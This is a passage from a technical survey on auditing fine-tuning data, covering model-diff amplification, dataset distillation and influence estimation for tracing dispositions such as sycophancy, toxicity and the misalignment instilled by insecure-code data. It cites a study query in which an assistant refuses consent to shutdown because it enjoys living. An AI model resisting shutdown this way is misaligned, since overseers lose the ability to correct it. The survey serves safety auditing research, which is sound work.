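CGE makes the new content easy to notice, but its output is repetitive. The iterative version produced more languages, but most of its output was English. For toxic text, ordinary sampling covered more groups than either version. A third of the ordinary samples were toxic, compared with one in a thousand passages in the training dataset. Without the untuned model's rate, it is hard to tell how much of that toxicity came from fine-tuning.

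An auditor who has the data can use the same score to rank its examples. Isonuma and Titov measured how well this ranking works with AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The AUROC reached 0.99 for the foreign-language passages and 0.95 for the toxic ones.

These tests concern content that is present in the data. A disposition is harder, because it may appear only in answers to questions that the data never raises. CGE applied to the insecure-code model would presumably generate insecure code, which an auditor could have found by reading the dataset. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a way to use the same contrast while the model answers chosen prompts. At each token, the program takes the logits *z*, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities,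 and exaggerates the change from fine-tuning:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When they asked the model what to do about a tiresome husband, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With α = 0.3, the rate was 1 in 30. The LLM judge counted some mild answers as harmful, such as a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving, so the rate of serious harm was probably lower.

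They also tried the method early in a reinforcement learning run on another small model, OLMo 2 1B. After 5% of the run, the model refused one harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, but the amplified version complied 1 time in 25. The finished model complied 1 time in 100. A short trial run could therefore help auditors detect an effect before the full run. Goodfire points out that amplification overstates how common a behaviour is, so it can show that a behaviour exists but not how often it occurs. It also works only on the prompts the auditor thinks to try.

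In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) run both models over ordinary web text, without special prompts, and count which tokens fine-tuning boosts most often. A model trained on documents about baking cakes, for example, may give extra probability to "cake" in unrelated text. For models with deliberately implanted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of the biases. The method also found more relevant words than an activation-based method at every dilution tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Kocher and colleagues see an advantage over amplified sampling, which can miss a behaviour whose tokens start out so improbable that the necessary boost would make the text incoherent.

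Boosted words mostly indicate subjects, though some reflect formatting. In one case, a whole group of tokens consisted of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. *Diff Mining* therefore helps an auditor decide what to ask the model about. Sampling can recover more detail in favourable cases. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) reports a contrastive method that recovers implanted facts word for word, including names and numbers.

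### Dispositions in harmless-looking text

Distilled text can instil a behaviour without displaying it. In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech, then generated text that was more probable under the original model than under the fine-tuned one. By the approximation above, training on such text should move the weights in the opposite direction to training on the hate speech. They fine-tuned larger models on this text and measured the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt would be toxic. For the kinds of hate speech in the training data, that chance fell from 0.58 to 0.29 for Llama-2-7B, from 0.78 to 0.28 for OPT-6.7B and from 0.60 to 0.33 for Falcon-7B. Fine-tuning on ordinary text from GPT-2 XL left Llama at 0.57, although it lowered Falcon to 0.46.

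Part of the fall may be due to repetition. These results come from the higher of two learning rates, which made Llama's continuations much more repetitive, and 25 similar continuations are less likely to include a toxic one than 25 varied ones. Llama's score on the MMLU exam also dropped from 41.7% to 36.3%. At the lower learning rate, its continuations stayed nearly as varied as before, but the chance of toxicity fell only to 0.55.

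A reader of the distilled text would not infer that it makes models less toxic. An automatic toxicity classifier gave it an average score of 0.003, compared with 0.008 for ordinary GPT-2 XL text, and both are close to zero. The largest difference that Lu and colleagues report is political. A classifier labelled 45% of the distilled text as left-leaning, down from 51%, and 30% as right-leaning, up from 23%. Text distilled toward toxicity would presumably look toxic. Whether a reader can see what a dataset teaches may therefore depend on whether the behaviour involves saying certain things or avoiding them.

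In the DASA experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on optimised embeddings that correspond to no real words, so people cannot read them. Qwen3-8B scored 74.9% on MMLU before fine-tuning, 78.1% after training on these embeddings and 77.0% after training on real text. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the embeddings with random vectors but kept the same tokens to predict, the score fell to 71.8%, which shows that the gain depended on the optimised inputs. Useful training data therefore need not be intelligible to people. However, the experiment concerns general ability, and nobody has shown that such inputs can instil a chosen disposition.

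### Recovering training data from weights

One way to guarantee readable text is to select it instead of generating it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, consider a developer who publishes a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning but keeps the fine-tuning data private. Their method, SELECT, searches a public collection of text for passages that would have changed the weights in the same way.

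For classification tasks, the tuned model first labels every passage, because the loss can't be computed without a label. The program then computes each passage's gradient for the last layer only and compresses it to 4,096 numbers. It selects passages one at a time so that their combined training step points from the original weights toward the tuned ones. It uses gradients from several points on the straight line between the two sets of weights, since a passage that helps at the start may not help later.

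Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 AG News articles to sort news into four topics. They then used their method, SELECT, to choose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh model on those. It reached 80.1% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for random passages and 88.3% for the real articles. Taking the passages with the best individual scores gave only 48.0%, because these tended to resemble one another. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to predict ordinary documents, its perplexity (lower is better) was 3.31 with random passages, 2.30 with passages chosen by SELECT and 2.01 with the real data.

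The selected text was barely closer in meaning to the real data than random text was. Morris and colleagues measured the distance for Llama as 1.331 with random passages and 1.329 with passages chosen by SELECT. They attribute the small difference to the public collection already being similar to the real data. Text can also match the real data's training effect without resembling it, as the small example with one weight showed. Matching a sum of gradients leaves even more room for the text to differ, because two passages together can push the weights in a direction that neither would alone.

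Some of the training signal also comes from the labels. In teacher-student distillation, where the tuned model labels the text, even random Wikipedia passages trained a fairly good news classifier. A passage about a stadium labelled "sport" could teach the category without resembling any article the developer used.

The result also depends on what the public collection contains. When Morris and colleagues searched Rotten Tomatoes film reviews instead of Wikipedia, accuracy on AG News was only 36.3%. When they added some of the real training data to the collection, accuracy and similarity both improved as its share grew. SELECT may help an auditor who suspects that a developer used a particular public dataset. If the real data is not in the collection, the passages SELECT returns are substitutes and are not evidence of what the developer used.

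### What the objective leaves out

Distillation preserves what its objective measures. This is usually the average loss on a task, or a gradient computed from it, and a rare behaviour has little effect on an average. Suppose that 99% of a dataset teaches accounting and 1% teaches flattery, and that the two groups have average gradients of equal length at right angles to each other. A synthetic set that reproduces only the accounting gradient then has a cosine similarity to the full gradient of

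$$\frac{0.99}{\sqrt{0.99^2 + 0.01^2}} \approx 0.99995$$

where 1 is a perfect match. Even with 10% flattery, the similarity would be 0.994. With room for only five synthetic examples, the program has almost nothing to gain by using one for flattery. *TAKE* (2026) raises a related problem with text distillation, that under extreme compression uninformative examples use up the available space unless the method weights examples by importance.

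Matching later in training would help in this example. Once the model has learned the accounting, that part of the gradient shrinks and flattery makes up more of what remains. But Yang and colleagues found that distilled images capture little of what a model learns late in training.

Distillation can lose an off-topic behaviour even if every example contributes to it. For the insecure-code dataset, the loss measures how well a model predicts code, so a synthetic set that reproduces only the coding could score as well as one that also reproduces the praise for Nazis. Distillation may also lose small details that matter. If a distilled version of the educational control dataset lost the mention of a security class, a reader could not tell it from the harmful dataset.

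An objective that preserved behaviour would have to compare the models' answers to prompts outside the training data. For a broad collection of prompts *Q*, one could choose *S* to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim Q}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{R(M,D)}(\cdot \mid q)\;\big\|\;p_{R(M,S)}(\cdot \mid q)\big)$$

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when both models give every possible answer the same probability. The auditor would not have to name any behaviour in advance. But this is an average too, so a rare behaviour could still vanish, and it requires the model trained on *D*, so it could explain a behaviour but not forecast one. Another option is to match behaviour rates directly, by minimising the sum of (*r_B*(*R(M, S)*) − *r_B*(*R(M, D)*))² over a list of behaviours. A term for flattery could then count as much as one for accounting, but only if the auditor had thought to list it.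 Rates come from counting sampled answers, so the program would also need a smooth substitute, such as the probability of a fixed set of flattering replies.

Either objective would depend on the choice of prompts. Dubiński and colleagues' diluted insecure-code model seemed almost harmless until they asked it to answer as a Python string, so *Q* would have to include such prompts. Even a synthetic set that met the objective perfectly could reproduce the behaviour without making it visible to a reader, as the bland text from *UniDetox* shows. For auditing, the objective would also have to measure how accurately someone who reads *S* can predict the behaviour rates of a model trained on *D*.

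## How does influence estimation link a behaviour to training examples?

Influence estimation scores each training example by how much it raised or lowered a chosen behaviour, whereas dataset distillation replaces the examples with new ones. Retraining without each example in turn would measure this influence directly, but it takes too many runs. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s that needs only the finished model. They use calculus to work out how the model would change if one example counted slightly more in training.

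### Giving one example slightly more weight

Suppose that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss over *n* examples:

$$L_D(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i, \theta)$$

Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes *L_D*(θ) + εℓ(*z*, θ). The lowest point moves from θ̂ to θ̂ + Δ. The gradient must be zero at the new lowest point:

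$$\nabla L_D(\hat\theta + \Delta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta + \Delta) = 0$$

When the weights move by a small Δ, a gradient changes by roughly its matrix of second derivatives times Δ. Let *H*, the Hessian, be that matrix for the average loss, and *H_z* the one for the loss on *z*. The gradient of *L_D* at θ̂ is zero, because θ̂ was the lowest point before the change. That leaves

$$\varepsilon \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta) + (H + \varepsilon H_z)\,\Delta \approx 0$$

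The term ε*H_z*Δ multiplies two small quantities, so Koh and Liang drop it and solve for Δ:

$$\Delta \approx -\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

This is the change in the weights. To get from there to a behaviour, the auditor needs a function φ(θ) that rises as the behaviour becomes more likely. A small change in the weights changes φ by ∇φ · Δ, and dividing by ε gives the influence of *z* on φ:

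$$I_\phi(z) = -\nabla\phi(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \hat\theta)$$

A positive influence means that more weight on *z* would strengthen the behaviour. Removing *z* is the same as setting ε to −1/*n*, so the predicted effect of removal is −*I*_φ(*z*)/*n*.

The last factor, ∇ℓ(*z*), is close to zero for an example the model already predicts almost perfectly and large for one it predicts badly, which is why outliers can have a lot of influence.

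The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the dataset. One example can move the weights only slightly in directions where the average loss rises steeply, but the same gradient moves them much further where the loss is nearly flat. Koh and Liang showed the effect with a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without *H*⁻¹, every training image of a 7 counted as helpful for recognising a test image of a 7. With *H*⁻¹ included, many of those 7s turned out to be harmful.

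The first factor, ∇φ, is the direction in which moving the weights strengthens the behaviour. An example that changes the weights considerably still has no influence on φ if the change is at right angles to that direction.

### The mean of four numbers

A case small enough to check by hand shows how the approximation goes wrong. Take the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and fit a single number θ to them with the loss ½(θ − *x*)². The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ̂ = 4. To predict where the fit will go without the 10, let φ(θ) = θ, which has a gradient of 1. The second derivative of each loss is 1, so *H* = 1. The loss on the 10 has the gradient 4 − 10 = −6, which makes its influence 6. The predicted fit after removal is

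$$4 + \frac{-6}{4} = 2.5$$

The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The formula gets the direction right but predicts a change of only 1.5, while the fit moves by 2.

The whole gap comes from the term that the derivation dropped. *H* averages the curvature of all four points, but removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature. Restoring the dropped term gives the exact change, −1.5/(1 − ¼) = −2. For a mean of *n* numbers, the estimate is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the true change, so the error is negligible with 6,000 examples. In a model with many weights, the error can still be large, because one unusual example can supply most of the curvature in some direction.

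The gap also grows when the auditor removes several examples at once. If the 3 is removed along with the 10, adding the two separate estimates gives 4 − 1.5 + 0.25 = 2.75, but the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. For a mean, the summed estimates understate the change by the fraction of the data removed, which is half here. In their retraining checks on bad advice, Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the examples at a time, which for a mean would make the predicted change a fifth too small. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to rank examples, since the shortfall is the same fraction for every set of that size.

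### What the estimate means for a neural network

The derivation assumed that training reached the single lowest point of the loss. Fine-tuning usually stops before that point, and in a large model many settings of the weights give the same loss. *H* may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) deals with both problems by replacing *H* with *G* + λ*I*. The Gauss–Newton matrix *G* approximates *H* but never has negative curvature, and the damping λ adds a little curvature in every direction, so the sum has an inverse.

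As a result, the score now estimates what would happen if someone took the finished model and adjusted it to fit *z* slightly better, with a penalty for moving the weights or changing the outputs on the training data. The auditor wants to know what would happen in a different training run, which can differ from the effect of this local adjustment. Grosse and colleagues checked their approximations against the local adjustment but left open how well it reflects training. They expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a model that happen during training.

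### Making it affordable

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang compute *H*⁻¹∇φ without writing out the matrix, using an iterative method that needs only products of *H* with a vector. One such calculation is enough to score the whole dataset, because each example's score is then the dot product of the result with that example's gradient. But the method can take thousands of iterations, and each takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

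Grosse and colleagues replaced the iterations with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which exploits the structure of a neural network's layers. Consider one weight matrix with *M* inputs and *P* outputs. For a single token, its gradient is the product of two vectors: the activations *a* that enter the layer and the gradient *s* of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. EK-FAC builds on an older approximation, K-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers and treats *a* and *s* as statistically independent. The curvature of the layer then splits into two small matrices:

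$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S, \qquad A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}], \quad S = \mathbb{E}[s s^{\top}]$$

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of *A* by the whole of *S*. For a 5,120 × 5,120 weight matrix, the full curvature has nearly 700 trillion entries, while *A* and *S* have about 26 million each. Inverting the two small matrices gives the inverse of their Kronecker product.

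The eigenvectors of *A* and *S* together define as many directions as the layer has weights. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction by multiplying an eigenvalue of *A* by an eigenvalue of *S*. EK-FAC keeps the same directions but measures the curvature along each one by averaging squared gradients over a sample of text. To apply the inverse, the program expresses ∇φ in terms of these directions, divides each component by its measured curvature plus λ, and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

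In tests by Grosse and colleagues, EK-FAC was about as accurate as the iterative method and orders of magnitude faster. They could therefore study models of up to 52 billion parameters, when the largest previous application had been to an image model with 300 million. They studied pretraining, not fine-tuning, and covered only the layers that process each token separately, leaving out attention. Scores can be much closer to the results of retraining when the approximations are less drastic. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on GPT-2 in which the rank correlation between scores and retraining results was 0.26 for EK-FAC and 0.98 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the entire training run.

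After the curvature has been estimated, most of the remaining computation goes into calculating a gradient for every training example. For a pretraining corpus, this takes as much computation as pretraining did. Grosse and colleagues first tried scoring only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses any influence between texts with different wording. Their better solution was to compute each training gradient once and compare it with many queries before discarding it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, have since used a newer method, TrackStar, to find which regions of the pretraining corpus Dolma3 support social reasoning.

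Computing one gradient per example takes roughly as much compute as another epoch of training, which is feasible because fine-tuning datasets are small. Storing the gradients is harder, but LoRA reduces the storage needed because an auditor can compute gradients for the LoRA matrices alone. If the developer trained only those matrices, this omits nothing, because no other weights changed. If the developer trained all the weights, using LoRA gradients is a further approximation.

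Random projection shrinks the gradients again. The program multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which reduces millions of entries to a few thousand while roughly preserving the dot products between gradients. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) used both techniques on Llama-2-7B with about 270,000 examples. LoRA reduced each gradient to less than 2% of the model's size, or up to 140 million numbers, and projection reduced it to 8,192. At two bytes per number, the gradients for each saved checkpoint take up about 4.4 gigabytes after projection, compared with as much as 75 terabytes before.

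Projecting gradients onto too few dimensions can drown the signal in noise. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), going from *d* dimensions to *k* shrinks the score of an influential example by a factor of about *k*/*d*, but the possible scores of unrelated examples shrink only with the square root of *k*/*d*. If *k* is a hundredth of *d*, the signal falls a hundredfold and the noise perhaps only tenfold. How small *k* can safely be depends on the signal's original strength, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

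### TracIn and gradient similarity

Several methods do without the Hessian altogether. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follow the training run itself. If one step trains on example *z* with learning rate η, the loss on a test example *z′* falls by about η∇ℓ(*z′*) · ∇ℓ(*z*). Their method, TracIn, adds up these reductions over all the steps that used *z*. Doing so exactly would mean replaying the whole run, so the practical version uses *k* saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θ_k:

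$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(z', \theta_i) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta_i)$$

Influence estimates depend on which checkpoints are used. In a test on handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full calculation better than the last one did, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off. On CIFAR-10, early checkpoints helped identify mislabelled deer and frogs, while later ones helped identify mislabelled trucks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, warns that relying on selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate.

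TracIn drops the curvature, so it ignores how later training steps amplify or undo earlier ones. In the example of the four numbers, training starts at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 1, and each number's score is the sum of its contributions to the fit. The first step takes θ from 0 to 4, and the 10 accounts for 2.5 of that. Longer training then inflates the scores without changing the model, because every further step leaves θ at 4 but adds 1.5 to the score of the 10 and subtracts 1.5 in total from the others.

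TracIn also measures something different from the effect of removing an example, which can be useful in an audit. Suppose a dataset contains two nearly identical examples of flattery. Removing either one may change nothing, because the model can still learn the same behaviour from the other, so an accurate leave-one-out score would be close to zero for both. TracIn credits both, which makes it more useful to an auditor who wants to know what taught the model to flatter. Leave-one-out scores are better for deciding whether to delete a single row.

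Gradient cosine similarity is simpler still. It divides the dot product of two gradients by their lengths, and Paulo and colleagues computed it at the final checkpoint only. This discards the training history, the curvature and the size of each example's effect. In the example of the four numbers, the 10 would score 1 and the others would each score −1, although removing the 1 moves the mean three times as far as removing the 3.

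Discarding the gradients' size avoids a bias towards short examples. Xia and colleagues found that averaging the loss over a response's tokens gives short responses larger gradients, so plain dot products strongly favour them, and selecting data that way produced markedly worse models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, also normalises gradients so that a few sentences with large gradients don't dominate.

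### LESS, TRAK and datamodels

LESS, the method of Xia and colleagues, adapts TracIn to the way developers actually fine-tune language models. They normally use Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight according to past gradients, so an example's gradient is not the direction in which the model moves. LESS replaces that gradient with the Adam step Γ and uses cosine similarity:

$$\text{Inf}(z, z') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar\eta_i \cos\big(\nabla \ell(z', \theta_i),\, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

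Here η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch *i*. The checkpoints come from a short warm-up run of four epochs on a random 5% of the data. LESS can therefore score examples the model has never trained on, so it is one of the few attribution methods suited to forecasting. Xia and colleagues designed it to choose useful training data, and models trained on the 5% it ranked highest often outperformed models trained on the full dataset. Like TracIn, LESS ignores the curvature of the loss. It also assumes that the warm-up run resembles the full run.

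*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) keeps the curvature but simplifies the network. A network near its final weights behaves roughly like a linear model whose input features are the gradients. TRAK projects these gradients to fewer dimensions and treats the problem as logistic regression, for which statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example. That formula corrects for the removed example's own share of the curvature, which caused the error with the four numbers. TRAK then averages the scores over a handful of separately trained models, so they depend less on the randomness of one training run. It misses any effect of an example that a linear model cannot represent.

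Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, use no gradients at all. They train many models on random subsets of the data, record how each one does on a chosen test example, and fit a linear regression to the results:

$$\hat f(S') = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i\, \mathbf{1}[z_i \in S']$$

The prediction for a subset *S′* is the sum of the coefficients of its examples, and βᵢ serves as the influence of example *i*. For CIFAR-10, 300,000 small networks were each trained on half of the 50,000 images, and the predictions for new subsets had a correlation above 0.99 with the actual results. The linear form leaves out interactions, such as when two examples matter only in combination.

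One advantage of datamodels for auditing dispositions is that the outcome can be anything an auditor can measure, including a behaviour rate. The obstacle is training time. The CIFAR-10 networks took 17 seconds each to train, but if a fine-tuning run took ten minutes, 10,000 runs would occupy one GPU for 69 days. That might be acceptable for a dataset of 150 examples, such as those of Ye and colleagues, but hardly for one of 6,000, which would need more runs to estimate all the coefficients.

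### Turning a disposition into a gradient

Every other method here needs ∇φ, the gradient of a function φ that measures the behaviour. If a judge measures sycophancy by counting sycophantic answers in a sample, that count can't be differentiated. The auditor therefore has to choose a differentiable substitute, and the resulting influence estimates depend on that choice.

The simplest substitute is the log-probability of a completion that shows the behaviour. Grosse and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks an AI assistant for consent to be shut down, and a completion in which the assistant refuses because it enjoys living and learning. They then looked for the training passages that most increased

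$$\phi(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{completion} \mid \text{prompt})$$

For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages had little in common with the query beyond short strings of words. One was a news report about an Israeli government that had "no right to continue existing". For a 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene of a spaceship's computer pleading with its crew to stay, and the next was about a man struggling to survive in a desert. These fit the query's theme much better, but it's hard to say whether they relate to a wish to survive, dramatic storytelling or both.

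A sycophantic completion becomes more probable if the model becomes more sycophantic, but also if it becomes more talkative, more informal or more inclined to discuss the same subject. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single query text therefore favours training examples with similar wording over those with similar meaning. Grosse and colleagues found that word order mattered too, as training passages had a substantial influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion.

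The alternative is to let the model write the completions and have a judge weight them. For one prompt *q*, let *s*(*y*) be 1 if answer *y* shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The behaviour rate is then the sum of *p*_θ(*y* | *q*)*s*(*y*) over all possible answers. Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability *p* is *p*∇log *p*, so

$$\nabla r_B = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\big[\,(s(y) - \bar s)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid q)\,\big]$$

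where *s̄* is the average score for that prompt. Subtracting the average leaves the expected value unchanged and makes estimates from a few samples less noisy. The judge never has to be differentiable, because its scores enter only as fixed weights. Apart from scaling, this is the direction in which a reinforcement learning step would move the model if it rewarded the behaviour. Quirke and colleagues built the recipe into Bergson, their software library for attribution.

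If three of ten sampled answers are flattering, the average score is 0.3, so each flattering answer gets a weight of 0.7 and each of the others gets −0.3. The weights sum to zero, so anything all ten answers share, such as being in English or giving advice, largely cancels out. A single chosen completion provides no such contrast, but an auditor could create one by subtracting the log-probability of a frank answer from that of a flattering one.

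Paulo and colleagues used this approach with 44 prompts and ten completions per prompt. A query built from half of the prompts worked as well as one built from all of them, so the scores were not specific to the exact questions. Queries built from one type of question, such as everyday personal advice, also carried over reasonably well to other types.

Judge weighting fails when the behaviour is too rare to sample. If none of the ten answers is flattering, or all of them are, every weight is zero and so is the gradient. A chosen completion has a gradient however improbable it is, so it still works for rare behaviours and for forecasts, where the starting model may not show the behaviour at all. Judge weighting seems clearly better for explaining something the tuned model does often, because it targets the rate of the behaviour itself.

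Kowal and colleagues suggest a third kind of query. They take a direction *v* in the model's activation space that corresponds to a trait such as "evil", and let φ be how far the activations at one layer point in that direction:

$$\phi(\theta) = v^{\top} a_\theta(x)$$

This avoids defining the trait by one piece of text, but someone must first find a direction that represents the trait. With EK-FAC, the method took nearly 20 minutes for 1,000 examples, about as long as ordinary influence functions. Dropping the Hessian and simplifying further reduces the method to little more than comparing *v* with each example's activations, which took one to two and a half minutes.

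### Behaviours that nobody queried

An influence score relates an example to one φ and contains no information about any other. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of influence functions for pretraining, warns that a high score may come from a feature that merely co-occurs with the property the auditor meant φ to measure. Judge weighting doesn't remove this problem. If the flattering answers are also longer than the frank ones, examples that teach long answers will still score well. Removing high-scoring examples also may not change the behaviour much. Rosser and Lee found this in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* for most of the ordinary behaviours they tried to filter out of OLMo models.

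A more basic limit is that an auditor has to think of a behaviour before querying for it. Extra queries take little extra compute because the training gradients do not depend on φ, and Grosse and colleagues could hold hundreds of queries in memory at once. An auditor can therefore work through a long list of possible dispositions, but a developer who queried a business-skills dataset only for rudeness and bias would learn nothing about dishonesty. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a method that can surface unexpected behaviours after training by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations.

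Self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss, needs no list. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a spam dataset and found that checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the dataset faster than checking them in order of loss, highest first. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, TracIn placed more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the top fifth of its ranking. But self-influence picks out examples that differ from the rest. In the insecure-code dataset every response has a security hole, so the holes would not make any example stand out.

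Even a behaviour on the list can go unnoticed if the prompts don't elicit it. The diluted insecure-code model of Dubiński and colleagues seemed almost harmless on the standard questions. A sample of 440 answers to those questions, the number Paulo and colleagues used, would contain fewer than two misaligned ones on average, too few for a reliable gradient. If the model were also instructed to answer as a Python string, about 110 of the 440 answers would be misaligned.

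## How accurate are influence estimates on large models?

An influence score is a prediction about retraining, so the natural test is to retrain and compare. Removing one example changes a model so little that the randomness of training can hide the effect, and researchers therefore usually remove many at once. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, set out the standard procedure. They draw *m* random subsets *S*₁, …, *S*ₘ of the training data, all of the same size, often 1% of the total. For each subset, they add up the scores of its examples to predict how φ, the measure of the behaviour, would change without them. They then retrain without the subset and record the actual change Δ. The linear datamodelling score (LDS) is the rank correlation between predictions and results:

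$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big[\hat\Delta(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{m},\ \big[\Delta(S_j)\big]_{j=1}^{m}\Big), \qquad \hat\Delta(S) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} I_\phi(z_i)$$

A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and guessing would give about 0. Because only the order counts, a method whose predictions are all ten times too small can still score 1.

### What a score is worth to an auditor

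If predictions and results follow a joint normal distribution, a method with an LDS of 0.25 has a 58% chance of correctly picking which of two random subsets would weaken the behaviour more if removed. The chance rises to 67% at an LDS of 0.5 and 93% at 0.97.

Auditors, however, remove the highest-scoring examples rather than random subsets, and hope that the behaviour fades. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the effects of examples simply add up, the ordinary correlation over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true influence of single examples. If the scores are also roughly bell-shaped, removing the top tenth of a ranking with an LDS of 0.25 therefore has about a quarter of the effect of removing the truly most influential tenth. For example, if removing a random tenth left the behaviour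 rate at 20% and removing the most influential tenth cut it to 4%, removing the top-ranked tenth would cut it to about 16%.

A low score may also be due to the retraining and not the estimate. Let *f* be the result of one retraining run and *f̂* the prediction. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \text{Var}(f)$$

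A better method can reduce the first part, but no method that uses only the data can reduce the second, which comes from random starting weights and data order. If this randomness contributes three times as much variance as the choice of subset, even a perfect prediction of the average result will score only about 0.5. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each filtered dataset, and averaging that many per subset would raise the maximum score to about 0.9.

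### Early criticisms

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) was the first large test of influence estimates on deep networks. It covered datasets from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet, and models from small networks to the 50-layer ResNet-50. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks, often wrong in deep and wide ones, and highly imprecise on ImageNet. They also depended on details such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the choice of test point.

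Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) went back to these experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They checked the estimates on models that meet the convexity assumption, where the loss has a single lowest point, and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the estimates. Leave-one-out results are very sensitive to randomness in retraining, according to *Under the Influence*, so an estimate that matches them poorly isn't necessarily wrong.

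In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues argued that practical influence estimates approximate a different quantity from leave-one-out retraining. One reason is damping. In the four-number example, removing the 10 lowers the mean by 2. The predicted fall is 1.5 without damping and 0.75 with a damping of λ = 1. Damping accounts for most of the gap between 0.75 and 2, so a more careful calculation would not close it.

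Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested influence functions on several language tasks in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and found that the method did poorly in most settings. They blamed errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged, and the way influence is defined, since a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

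The last objection, which would be the most damaging, seems too broad because the formula already ignores weight changes that don't affect φ. It is stronger when φ is the loss on one piece of text but the auditor cares about a disposition. Later work has largely answered the other two objections, at least for short training runs, with methods that don't use the inverse Hessian or assume that training has converged.

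### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, fixes the random seed, so the same data always produces the same model and the variance term above disappears. It then treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates it. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of example *i* in the loss, which is 1 if the example is included and 0 if it is not, and let *s_t* be the state of the model and optimiser after *t* steps. The program starts from the finished model and works backwards:

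$$g_T = \nabla\phi(s_T), \qquad g_t = \Big(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial s_t}\Big)^{\top} g_{t+1}, \qquad \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \Big(\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}\Big)^{\top} g_{t+1}$$

Here *g_t* is the sensitivity of φ to the state after *t* steps. The final sum adds up example *i*'s contributions from every step that used it, allowing for how later steps amplified or undid them. With the four numbers, MAGIC's credit for the 10 is 2.5 after one step and 1.5 after any larger number of steps. The 1.5 matches the influence formula, whereas TracIn's credit kept growing.

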